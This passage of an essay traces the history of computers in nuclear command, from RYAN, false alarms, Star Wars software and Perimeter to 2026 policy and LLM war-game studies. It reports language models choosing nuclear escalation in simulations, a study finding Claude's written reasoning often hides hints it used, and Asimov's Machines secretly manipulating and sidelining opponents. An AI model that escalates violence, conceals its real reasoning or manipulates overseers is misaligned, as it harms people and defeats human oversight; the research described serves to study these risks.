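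Based on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records, Miles thinks RYAN was little more than a research project when the scare supposedly peaked, during a NATO exercise in November 1983. A month earlier, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence had told the East Germans that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. The Warsaw Pact's intelligence services didn't settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Many of their own people distrusted the idea of analysing intelligence by computer. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, pointed out that American computers kept mistaking geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and said the Soviet government should be just as sceptical of its own computers. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

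Miles's evidence about the warning system is strong because it comes from the people who were supposed to run it. It's less decisive about the strength score, because the KGB could have had a working program for comparing the two economies and armed forces while it was still arguing with its allies about details of the warning system, such as car parks. But the board's account of the comparison program relies on sources that the censors have mostly removed, and nobody has produced one of the monthly reports to the Politburo. If such reports existed, they probably made already worried leaders a little more worried. There isn't enough evidence to say that a computer brought the Soviet Union close to attacking, though it isn't known how its leaders would have reacted to another five-point drop in the score.

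### Language models in a crisis

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have revived the idea of simulating governments. They are trained on a great deal of writing about history and strategy, and they can play a leader in ordinary language, so researchers don't need to represent hostility with an equation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns.

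In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced a planned move and then chose its actual one. Its 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the RAND strategist Herman Kahn. Both sides moved at the same time. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one and informed only the side whose move it had changed.

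In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances, counting its game against itself as two.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
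| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In one of the three cases in the last column, Gemini chose all-out war. The other two were GPT-5.2's, and both were accidents that made an already extreme move worse. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The rules of the game explain some of these alarming results. In each turn, territory went to whichever side had escalated further, and a side that gained enough of it won. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the rules for winning gave no weight to dead civilians, which is the kind of scoring Wiener had warned about. A player trying to win such a game has good reason to use nuclear weapons, so a model's choices in it are weaker evidence than they seem of what the same model would tell a president. But the models behaved very differently under the same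 rules, so the rules can't explain everything. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear threats.

Payne's most worrying finding is that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often in games with a deadline. In games without one, it rarely used them and lost all four of its matches against the other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it used them every time and won six of its eight matches. If the six wins had been scattered at random over the twelve matches, the chance of all six falling in games with deadlines would be only about 3 percent. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but the games with deadlines also had different stories, such as a regime about to fall, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the two. He also says that 21 games are too few to be confident about everything he found, and that newer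 models may behave differently.

Payne cites other studies with broadly similar results. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave the same crisis between the United States and China to language models and to national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by how the researchers described the situation. This is a better test than the Hermanns' simulation of 1914 because it compares the simulation with many people instead of a single event. But the experts were also playing a game, and we don't know how they would act in a real crisis.

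An earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) suggests that the differences between models may be fairly stable. The models played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, making nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's model exploited opponents that cooperated, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when it did much worse as a result. If Rapoport was right about how to escape the dilemma, OpenAI's model took the better approach but faced opponents that didn't cooperate in return.

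Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and he sees them mainly as a way to study crises. A foreign ministry would be more tempted to use their forecasts. In games without deadlines, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were off by an average of only 85 points on an escalation ladder that went up to 1,000. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to winning on the second-to-last turn. GPT-5.2 had made nuclear threats without carrying them out, and Claude predicted that it would stage a harmless nuclear demonstration. Instead, GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out attack and won.

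## Could a computer start a nuclear war?

Payne invented the deadlines in his war games as part of a story, but nuclear forces face real deadlines because missiles are fast. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have reached the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast could have arrived in 10. These short deadlines put governments under more pressure to let machines decide than any economic problem did.

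### How many minutes are left?

*Launch on warning* means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. The argument for it is that an enemy knows where a country's missile silos are and may destroy them if the country waits.

Suppose, with rough and partly invented figures, that satellites and computers take 2 minutes to detect and report a launch. Officers take 5 minutes to check the report and 3 more to reach the president and explain it. After the president decides, it takes 3 minutes to send the order and prove that it is genuine, and 5 for the crews to launch. These steps take 18 minutes, which leaves the president 12 minutes to decide in a 30-minute attack. In a 10-minute attack, there isn't time for the other steps, so the country would have to skip some of them, give them to a computer or accept the loss of its missiles.

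Borning (1987), a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought it would be "quite impossible at present" to run nuclear forces without computers. But he said the short warning times came from "current nuclear strategies", which can change. A country whose missile submarines would survive an attack can wait to see whether a warning is real. American governments kept the ability to launch on warning while saying they didn't depend on it.

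Waiting is valuable because nobody can recall a missile, whereas a bomber crew can turn around if the alarm proves false an hour later. Under launch on warning, officers who discover the error in the 25th minute are too late to stop the missiles. The physicist Ashton Carter (1985) suggested that some uncertainty might remain however good the equipment and training were.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

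In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn imagined the extreme case, in which a country spends perhaps $10 billion to build a device that can kill everyone on Earth, and connects it to a computer with sensors all over the country's territory. If the computer detects, say, five nuclear explosions there, it sets off the device. No official has to act, so the response can't fail because someone loses his nerve.

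Kahn compared the doomsday machine with a list of qualities he wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine did well on most of them, but he rejected it because nobody could control it. If it failed, it would kill too many people, too automatically.

Even a small chance of failure makes this objection serious. The world had about 3 billion people in 1960. If engineers could limit the chance of a mistake that killed everyone to 1 in 1,000 a year, the machine would still kill an average of 3 million people a year, even if no enemy ever attacked. It might be worth having if it prevented a war that was otherwise likely, but its owner would have to be very sure of both the chance of a mistake and the chance of war without the machine.

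Kahn used the Doomsday Machine to test ideas about deterrence and wasn't proposing that anyone build it. Launch on warning resembles it in some ways, since it also makes retaliation faster and more certain, which leaves less time to discover a mistake. The main difference is that under launch on warning the president has 12 minutes to decide whether to retaliate, whereas the machine would retaliate automatically.

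### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon, and its computer reported a missile attack with near certainty. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of a pulse. The moon's echo takes about 2.58 seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. If it sends one every 0.04 seconds, for example, the echo arrives 0.02 seconds after the 65th pulse. A computer that matches the echo to that pulse will place the moon about 1,900 miles away instead of 240,000.

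The popular account *Brightness Falls from the Air* describes visiting business people watching a panel light up at NORAD, the North American air-defence command. It wrongly sets the scene under Cheyenne Mountain, where the command centre didn't open until years later. In the usual version of the story, the Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack seem unlikely, and no warheads landed.

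On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from an exercise. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had put a training tape into a NORAD computer by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* instead points to routine testing of an overworked computer system. Wright (2016) says in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* that the computer "inexplicably" passed the data on to the main warning centres.

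Kimball (2019) reports that American bombers and missiles went on full alert and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers then checked the sensors directly. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the satellites could detect missile launches almost anywhere on Earth, and the radars could detect missiles from nearby submarines. Neither showed an attack, so the officers cancelled the alert. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter about the "tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, said such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

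A chip fault caused a false alarm at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska on 3 June 1980. At 1:26 a.m., according to Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, a display there showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack, but bomber crews still started their engines. The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980* reports that the screens showed 2 missiles, then 0, then 200, which helped to reveal the error.

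NORAD's computer constantly sent test messages to check that its lines were working. They looked like real warnings, with zeros in the space for the number of missiles. A faulty chip, worth less than a dollar, turned some of the zeros into twos, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. Investigators also blamed "faulty message design" (UPI, 2019). A simple check would have caught the error. If the computer had sent the sum of the digits with each message, a receiver that got 200 with a sum of 0 could have detected the mismatch.

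In the most famous story about these alarms, William Odom, a military assistant, wakes Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, with a call at three in the morning to say that 2,200 Soviet missiles are on their way. Kimball dates the call to June 1980, but the National Security Archive's page dates it to November 1979. Odom's notes from the time raise doubts about whether the call happened as Brzezinski remembered it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which tries to reconstruct the episode from declassified documents, also finds differences between the accounts.

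On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one Minuteman missile and then several more. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, reported a false alarm. He had a "funny feeling", as Gizmodo quotes it, and thought the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches.

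Petrov had no authority to launch a counterattack, though Gizmodo credits him with deciding against one. He decided what to tell his superiors, who could have waited for the radars or disbelieved him. His judgment was still important. The Soviet government was then collecting signs of a surprise attack under the name RYAN, and Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that at its peak the government kept thousands of warheads ready for use at short notice.

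### Skill or luck?

People caught all four errors, and in 1979 and 1980 they used checks designed for the purpose. The errors in those years arose in the computers that handled the sensors' reports, so officers could call the radar sites and learn that the sensors had detected nothing. This is good evidence for keeping several sensors and letting officers talk directly to the people who run them.

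It also shows how a shared computer can defeat the purpose of having more than one sensor. Suppose that satellites and radars each give a false alarm one day in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if all their reports pass through a computer that produces false data showing an attack one day in 1,000, both sensors will appear to confirm a false attack about once in three years.

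In 1960 and 1983 the sensors themselves were wrong, and people had to rely more on context. Slemon's question worked because Khrushchev happened to be in New York. Petrov could reject five missiles as implausible, but he might have had more trouble with 500. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that relations between the superpowers were fairly calm in November 1979, which made officers sceptical from the start. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan less than seven weeks later, and relations were bad by June 1980, but officers were sceptical then too.

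Four false alarms that didn't lead to war are too few to show how safe the system was. If each had a 1 in 5 chance of starting one, there would still have been a 41 percent chance of avoiding war. A defender of the system could point instead to all 151 false alarms that a Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted in 18 months, only four of which led to orders raising the alert level of bombers and missiles. This is a better sample, but even if each alarm had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in disaster, there would have been about a 22 percent chance that all 151 passed harmlessly.

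So the record shows that the system didn't fail often, but it can't show that the system was safe enough for weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people. The record also comes mostly from people who believed they had time to check. Schaefer pointed out in *'Launch On Warning'* that people were used to hearing "It's a computer problem" about their bills and bank statements and accepted some risk from computers in everyday life. Unlike a nuclear launch, though, a mistake on a bank statement can be corrected the next month.

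### A defence without the president

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". That October DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published Strategic Computing, a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help command a group of warships.

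DARPA argued that battles were becoming too fast for people and too unpredictable for ordinary programs, and that AI could handle both problems. Its extreme example was missile defence, which it expected to need "almost complete reliance" on automated systems. A missile is easiest to hit while its engines are burning, in the first three to five minutes of flight. After that it can release several warheads and many decoys. If detecting the launch takes a minute, the system has two to four minutes left to identify the targets, get permission and destroy them.

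At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in April 1984, Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, accepted that a computer might have to decide to fire. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president he was out of the process, and Keyworth said he certainly hadn't. Senator Joseph Biden worried that a mistake could provoke the Soviets into a real attack. Cooper suggested there might be technology to stop the president from making a mistake, but this didn't reassure Biden.

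Cooper and Keyworth had a reasonable case for automating missile defence. If a false alarm triggers a defensive system, it wastes some ammunition, but if it triggers a missile launch at Moscow, it starts a war. The difference is smaller if the defensive weapons can also destroy satellites, since an attack on the other side's warning satellites might look like the start of a first strike. It is also smaller for some of the proposed designs, which relied on nuclear explosions in space. Automating defence would still be much less dangerous than automating a missile launch, though critics sometimes wrote as if the two were equally bad.

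In 1984, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, members of the new group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, published an assessment of DARPA's plan. They argued that every computer system, including an AI system, may act inappropriately in situations its designers didn't anticipate. DARPA wanted AI because war is unpredictable, but the three thought this was the best reason not to trust it. They opposed using such systems for any decision that could have devastating consequences.

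Smith (1985) then argued that a mathematical proof of a program's correctness can show only that the program does what its specification says. He acknowledged steady progress in such proofs, including some for small operating systems. But the specification rests on a model of the world, which the proof doesn't check. The Thule radar's model left out the moon, so it would not have helped to prove that the program reported every object between the radar and the horizon as a possible missile.

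### Parnas resigns

The Strategic Defense Initiative's managers asked David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel on the computing the project would need. He was an unlikely protester, an American citizen with secret clearances who had consulted for the Navy for over a decade. The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) reports that the panel's nine members were to get $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his letter.

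Parnas, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, set out several reasons why nobody could trust the software:

- Programs don't behave smoothly. A bridge that holds 10 tons and 30 tons will hold 20, but a program that works for 10 targets and 30 may fail at 20.
- The programmers would have to plan for missiles and decoys that they had never seen, built by people trying to fool them.
- Computers and sensors would be failing, or under attack, while the program ran.
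- Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before the war.
- Large programs usually become reliable because people use them, find errors and fix them. A missile attack would be over before anyone could do this.

A program's behaviour can depend on so many combinations of conditions that testing covers almost none of them. Suppose it depends on 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain satellite is working. There are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a machine that tests a million a second needs about 13 days to get through them all. With 60 questions, it needs about 37,000 years. Programmers don't usually need to test every combination, because most of the questions don't affect each other, but they do have to be right about which ones do.

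Parnas also thought AI would make things worse, because many AI programs relied on rules of thumb that usually worked but failed unpredictably.

Some scientists thought that Parnas had been too hasty about a system that nobody had designed yet. "There are other opinions," said Charles Seitz, another member of the panel, in the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. The panel, called the Eastport Study Group, concluded in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) that engineers could develop the computers and software within several years. It agreed with Parnas that a single, tightly coordinated program would be a bad idea, and recommended battle stations that could work largely on their own, so that an error in one wouldn't spread and engineers could test them separately.

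This would help with some of Parnas's problems. If 100 stations run separately and one crashes, the other 99 keep firing. But they would probably all run the same program, so a decoy that fools one would fool them all. Stations that never communicate may also all shoot at the same warhead and leave the next one alone.

Defenders also said that the system didn't have to be perfect. If the Soviets fired 6,000 warheads and the defence stopped 90 percent, the 600 that got through would be a catastrophe for American cities. But a Soviet general couldn't know which 600 would get through, so he couldn't count on destroying America's missiles. Parnas's best answer was that nobody would know whether the defence would stop 90 percent or 10. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reports that he warned Congress in December 1985 of "catastrophic" failure and said that the country could not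 have confidence that the software would ever work.

Parnas couldn't prove that the software would fail, and headlines with the word "impossible" overstated what he had shown. In a later interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he said he resigned because "it would not be possible to build a system that we could trust". This claim is weaker but much better, and it is enough to rule out Reagan's original hope of making nuclear weapons obsolete, because a country would have to trust the shield completely before giving up its missiles. It is a less serious objection to a partial defence that only makes an attack harder to calculate.

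In a 1987 review, Borning applied similar reasoning to existing warning systems. He was concerned that no known method of design or testing could make computers reliable enough for a policy of launching before anyone had confirmed an attack, though he didn't think the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had brought the world very close to war. He didn't object to computers as such, and noted that they helped to verify arms control agreements and could be useful in a crisis management centre.

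### Can a president delegate war to a computer?

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, asked the courts to stop launch on warning, with support from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Johnson argued that launch on warning hands that power to a machine because Congress couldn't meet in time. The president might take part, but would have only a few minutes and no information except what the computer supplied. Johnson was therefore claiming that a system that officially only recommended a launch would in practice decide on it.

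A district court dismissed the case in July 1984, saying it raised political issues that courts are not competent to decide. Johnson appealed, and his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, told three judges in San Francisco that Johnson wanted a declaration that the capability was unconstitutional, according to the transcript of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Clifford Johnson v. Caspar Weinberger* (1985). He lost again in November 1985, this time because the appeals court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985).

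The appeals court's reason could make the policy impossible to challenge. War plans are secret, so a citizen can't prove what the policy is until the government uses it, and by then there may be no court to hear the case. The district court's reason is easier to defend, because a judge would have had to decide how many minutes a president needs and whether the country could accept losing its silos. Johnson brought another case, which the same appeals court rejected in 1988.

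Neither of the first two rulings declared it lawful for a president to leave the decision to a computer. Johnson also didn't have to show that the computers were unreliable. He argued that even a perfect warning system would be unlawful if it left the president nothing to do but agree.

### The dead hand

While Americans argued about this in public, the Soviet Union was secretly building Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed its leaders. Its rockets would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles that had survived. Blair (1993) revealed the system to American newspaper readers in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, and described a test on 13 November 1984 in which the Soviets fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart.

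Blair wrote that the Soviet Perimeter system allowed the Soviets to launch thousands of warheads "automatically" if an attack killed or cut off the top commanders. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on it, described a less automatic system, which leaders had to switch on during a crisis. It then used sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If there had been explosions and nobody answered, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch the rockets. Soviet designers had also considered a version without the officers, and people who worked in the programme disagree about whether that version ever existed.

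Yarynich's account is more detailed and he knew the system from the inside, so it is probably more accurate. But the officers in the bunker may not be much of a safeguard. They would know that the sensors had reported explosions and that Moscow was silent, and they would have few ways to find out why. They would need unusual character to do nothing.

Yarynich and another Soviet official, Zheleznyakov, also said that Perimeter made war less likely. In an interview quoted in *Perimeter, again*, Zheleznyakov said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads" who might want to launch too early. This argument is serious, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a leader counts launching at a false alarm as a loss of 1,000, and failing to retaliate against a real attack as a loss of 100, he should launch only if he is more than 91 percent sure that the attack is real. Because Perimeter makes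 retaliation likely even after he is dead, it might reduce the loss from waiting to 20, which raises that threshold to 98 percent. A leader who is 95 percent sure would then wait, although he would have launched if he didn't have Perimeter.

This would also explain why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. A doomsday machine can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, but it can still calm the leaders who own it. The explanation is weaker, though, because it comes from people who had helped to build the system. Perimeter also creates a risk, because an accident or an earthquake could set off the sensors during a crisis just as communications with Moscow fail.

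IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* says the system entered service in 1985. Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer of the Russian missile forces, has said it still works and that Russia has improved it.

### The rules in late 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of checking whether either side kept to it. Under the US defence authorisation act for 2025, it is also US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. This provision sets policy for the Pentagon but does not ban any particular system.

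The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025, when it passed resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The main text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems. Every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained (RSIS, *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). The United States voted against it (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

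The 2024 statement is about the decision to launch, while the resolution covers the whole system of command and communications, where governments might want AI to sort satellite data or detect hackers. Endorsing the statement and voting against the resolution a year later is therefore not necessarily hypocritical. India, which also didn't vote for the resolution, told a UN committee in October 2026 that it supports the principle that humans should take the decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

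The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The statements from both governments in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) don't mention nuclear weapons. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement he described is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The word "involved" could also fit almost any point on the scale of delegation.

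Countries without nuclear weapons kept pushing for human control over them. Mexico announced that it was promoting an international initiative to stop AI from deciding whether to use weapons of mass destruction, according to Luna (2026), in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted their conference, AP reported.

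None of these commitments would have prevented the false alarms of 1979, 1980 or 1983, because people already controlled the decision to launch. The danger was that computers gave those people false information. Preventing that requires rules about what goes into the warning system, and the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* proposes some. It recommends keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether, on the grounds that nobody can assure its reliability, and replacing software with simpler hardware wherever possible. It expresses doubt that the Pentagon is willing to do this.

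## Would people stop overruling the machine?

Promises to keep nuclear weapons under human control depend on people being willing to overrule a computer. Several writers between 1962 and 1980 thought people would lose that willingness through habit, even if no machine tried to take control.

### Giving up judgement

Donald Michael, a social psychologist, made the most detailed case in *Cybernation* (1962). He invented the title word to cover both automation and computers. The US government already had 524 computers, and he thought it would have to rely on them more because its problems involved too much data for people to handle in time. Only the government could afford to collect that data, and people who didn't know a program's assumptions couldn't fully understand its forecasts.

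Michael thought that even if opposition parties had the government's data and programs, and computers to run them on, most people couldn't judge which of two competing programs was right. He believed this was already true of military policy. Secrecy kept laymen from seeing calculations they probably wouldn't have understood anyway, and even some officers didn't fully understand how the programs related to the real world.

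Michael expected Congress to lose responsibility too. A congressman who votes for a one-year programme can expect voters to ask him about it at the next election. If computers produced plans that ran for decades, the results would arrive long after he had left office. Michael thought some of the congressman's responsibility would then pass to "the machines that invented the plans".

One answer to Michael is that people have always relied on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. People can judge a weather model without understanding it, by checking its forecasts against the weather. This works well for forecasts that can be checked soon and often, but it's little help with a thirty-year plan, or with a nuclear strategy that nobody wants to test.

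Two years later, Burck described the fear that computers' neat decisions would "beguile men into abdicating" their duty to make the important ones. He reported a warning in *Science* by David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler. Their example was a new highway. A computer can work out a route from physical factors, and because its answer shows no sign of doubt, planners may accept it without asking whether the road will spoil the places it passes through. Good's joke about putting his oracles in impressive boxes relied on the same readiness to trust a machine.

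Burck thought the warning was one-sided and based on supposition. He argued that programming a computer forces people to state their problems more carefully, and that smarter competitors would easily beat a company that abdicated to its machines. The point about competition is a good one for businesses, but a government has no competitor that could take over its tax system by running a better one. Competition can also discourage firms from giving up their computers. Michael pointed out that a firm that regretted its computers would have to pay to remove them and then pay again to rebuild the old way of working, without knowing whether its rivals would do the same.

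In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published by U.S. News & World Report on 24 February 1964, a few weeks before his death, Wiener said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". He said that letting machines become smarter than people would be suicide rather than assassination. He thought people used computers intelligently in 10 percent of cases, but didn't explain how he had arrived at the figure. He also thought they often used a machine "to buy intelligence that isn't there". For war, he wanted systems that would show leaders what would happen if they pushed the button in many different circumstances, and when not to push it.

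Laziness is only part of the explanation, because Michael's congressman couldn't check the program however hard he tried. Stricter bosses would therefore solve only part of the problem, and the program would also have to be replaced with one whose calculations officials could follow.

Wiener also mentioned cowardice, and Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's elite civil-service school, made a similar point in *Le Monde* on 11 October 1980, in an article reprinted by Pièces et main d'œuvre. Kalfon wrote that France had 120,000 computerised files and that the average French person appeared in 200 of them. He argued that such machines make their owners more efficient but no wiser, and that people always choose the questions. Hiding behind a machine that can't be held responsible was, he wrote, simply giving up freedom. He was writing about people in general, but the point fits officials well,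 since a clerk who says that the computer refused an application leaves out that somebody decided to let it refuse.

### Programs nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to incomprehensible programs, by which he meant large systems that teams build up over years. Programmers fix a fault or add a feature, then leave for other jobs, and their successors add more without knowing why the earlier pieces are there. Eventually nobody can predict what the program will do in an unusual case, but the organisation that uses it can't work without it.

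The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the program. If programmers have made 50 changes and any two might conflict, there are 1,225 pairs to check. With 500 changes, there are 124,750. Good programmers keep most parts of a program separate so that they don't have to check every pair, but this is hard when they are patching somebody else's work in a hurry.

One of Weizenbaum's examples came from the secret American bombing of Cambodia in 1969 and 1970, when the military used its computers to turn records of strikes there into records of strikes in South Vietnam. By his account, senior officials cleared to read the secret reports believed them because they came from a computer. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later complained that the military had become slaves to its "damned computers". But people had decided to falsify the records, and Moorer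 was blaming the computers for that decision, an excuse Kalfon would later object to.

Nobody understands a whole ministry, just as nobody understands the whole of a large program. An auditor can rerun a program with different figures and see what changes, which is impossible with a committee. But the auditor can ask a committee member why a rule exists, and can't learn the reason for a line of code if the programmer left without explaining it.

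Donald Michie, a British AI researcher who had worked on codebreaking with Turing during the Second World War, proposed a remedy in the 1980s, which was to require machines to reason in terms people could follow. One of his examples was an automated steel mill in the Netherlands, where the operators had become unsure when to step in.

Chess shows the problem more clearly. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, compiled a table of the best move in every position with a king and queen against a king and rook. The table gave no reasons for the moves. Walter Browne, a grandmaster, bet that he could beat it with the queen. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but he failed to win within the 50 that the rules allowed, because the table's defence relied on moves that no human player would make. After studying, he tried again and won on the 50th move.

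Michie said that such a table falls outside the "human window" because it uses an enormous memory and hardly any reasoning. A program that searches millions of moves falls outside it for the opposite reason. People remember a moderate number of patterns and reason a few steps ahead, and Michie wanted programs built from rules that stayed within similar limits and used the concepts that human experts use.

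A rule like Michie's, which requires readable programs, may make the machine less accurate. In a made-up example, an opaque program is right 95 percent of the time and a readable one 92 percent. If officials can catch half of the readable program's errors and none of the opaque program's, the readable one ends up better, at 96 percent. But if the opaque program is right 99 percent of the time, the rule would make decisions worse.

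Language models can solve hard problems and explain their solutions in plain English, but the explanation may not describe how the model got its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only about a quarter of the time. Michie wanted programs that produced their answers by following readable rules, so that reading the rules would show how the program had actually reached its answer.

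### Why not pull the plug?

A newspaper editorial of the early 1960s reassured readers that "one can always pull out the plug" (reported in Ascher, 1962, *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*). Minsky answered in *Life* that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy "is like cutting off its food supply". In 1970, Darrach thought dependence on computers was already irreversible, and gave as examples the telephone and power grids, the airlines, the mail and the distribution of food.

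The cost of switching a program off matters because officials will rarely be certain that anything is wrong. Suppose a faulty program would do $10 billion of damage. In its first year, the clerks it replaced are still around, and switching it off would cost $200 million. Officials should do so if they think there is more than a 2 percent chance that the program is faulty. Ten years later the clerks have gone, switching it off would cost $6 billion, and officials should do so only if they think the chance is more than 60 percent. They could be just as diligent as before and still ignore a warning that would have led them to switch the program off in its first year.

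Officials make a sensible choice each time they defer to the machine, so this problem is different from laziness. It is also hard to fix later, because officials then need much stronger evidence to overrule the machine than they did in the first year, and fewer people are left who could find it.

Keeping some people who can do the work by hand is an obvious precaution, but their skills may fade. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. If the AI did cause it, then within a few months doctors became noticeably worse at a skill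 they had practised for years.

Minsky added that the Soviet Union was only about three years behind in AI, so that with the American system switched off, "they would have us at their mercy". The argument is stronger for defence than for the economy. A country that ran its budget by hand for a month would lose money but could probably recover, while one that turned off its missile warning during a crisis might not. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert sensibly concluded that people had to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of such systems.

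### Two machines in fiction

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) imagines a world economy that four Machines have run well for years. Over ten generations, each Machine designed a better successor, and people can no longer check the results. Then small problems appear, such as a steel company producing too much and a canal falling behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, discovers that some of the people in charge belong to a movement opposed to the Machines, and he suspects them of ignoring the Machines' instructions.

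The robot psychologist Susan Calvin says disobedience doesn't matter, because the Machines treat it as data. If a Machine needs 100 tons of steel from a director who always adds 10 percent to its figures, it can ask him for 91. He thinks he has overruled the Machine, but it still gets its 100 tons. Calvin thinks the Machines also caused the small failures on purpose, to move their opponents into less important jobs, and that they don't explain themselves because the explanation would hurt people's pride.

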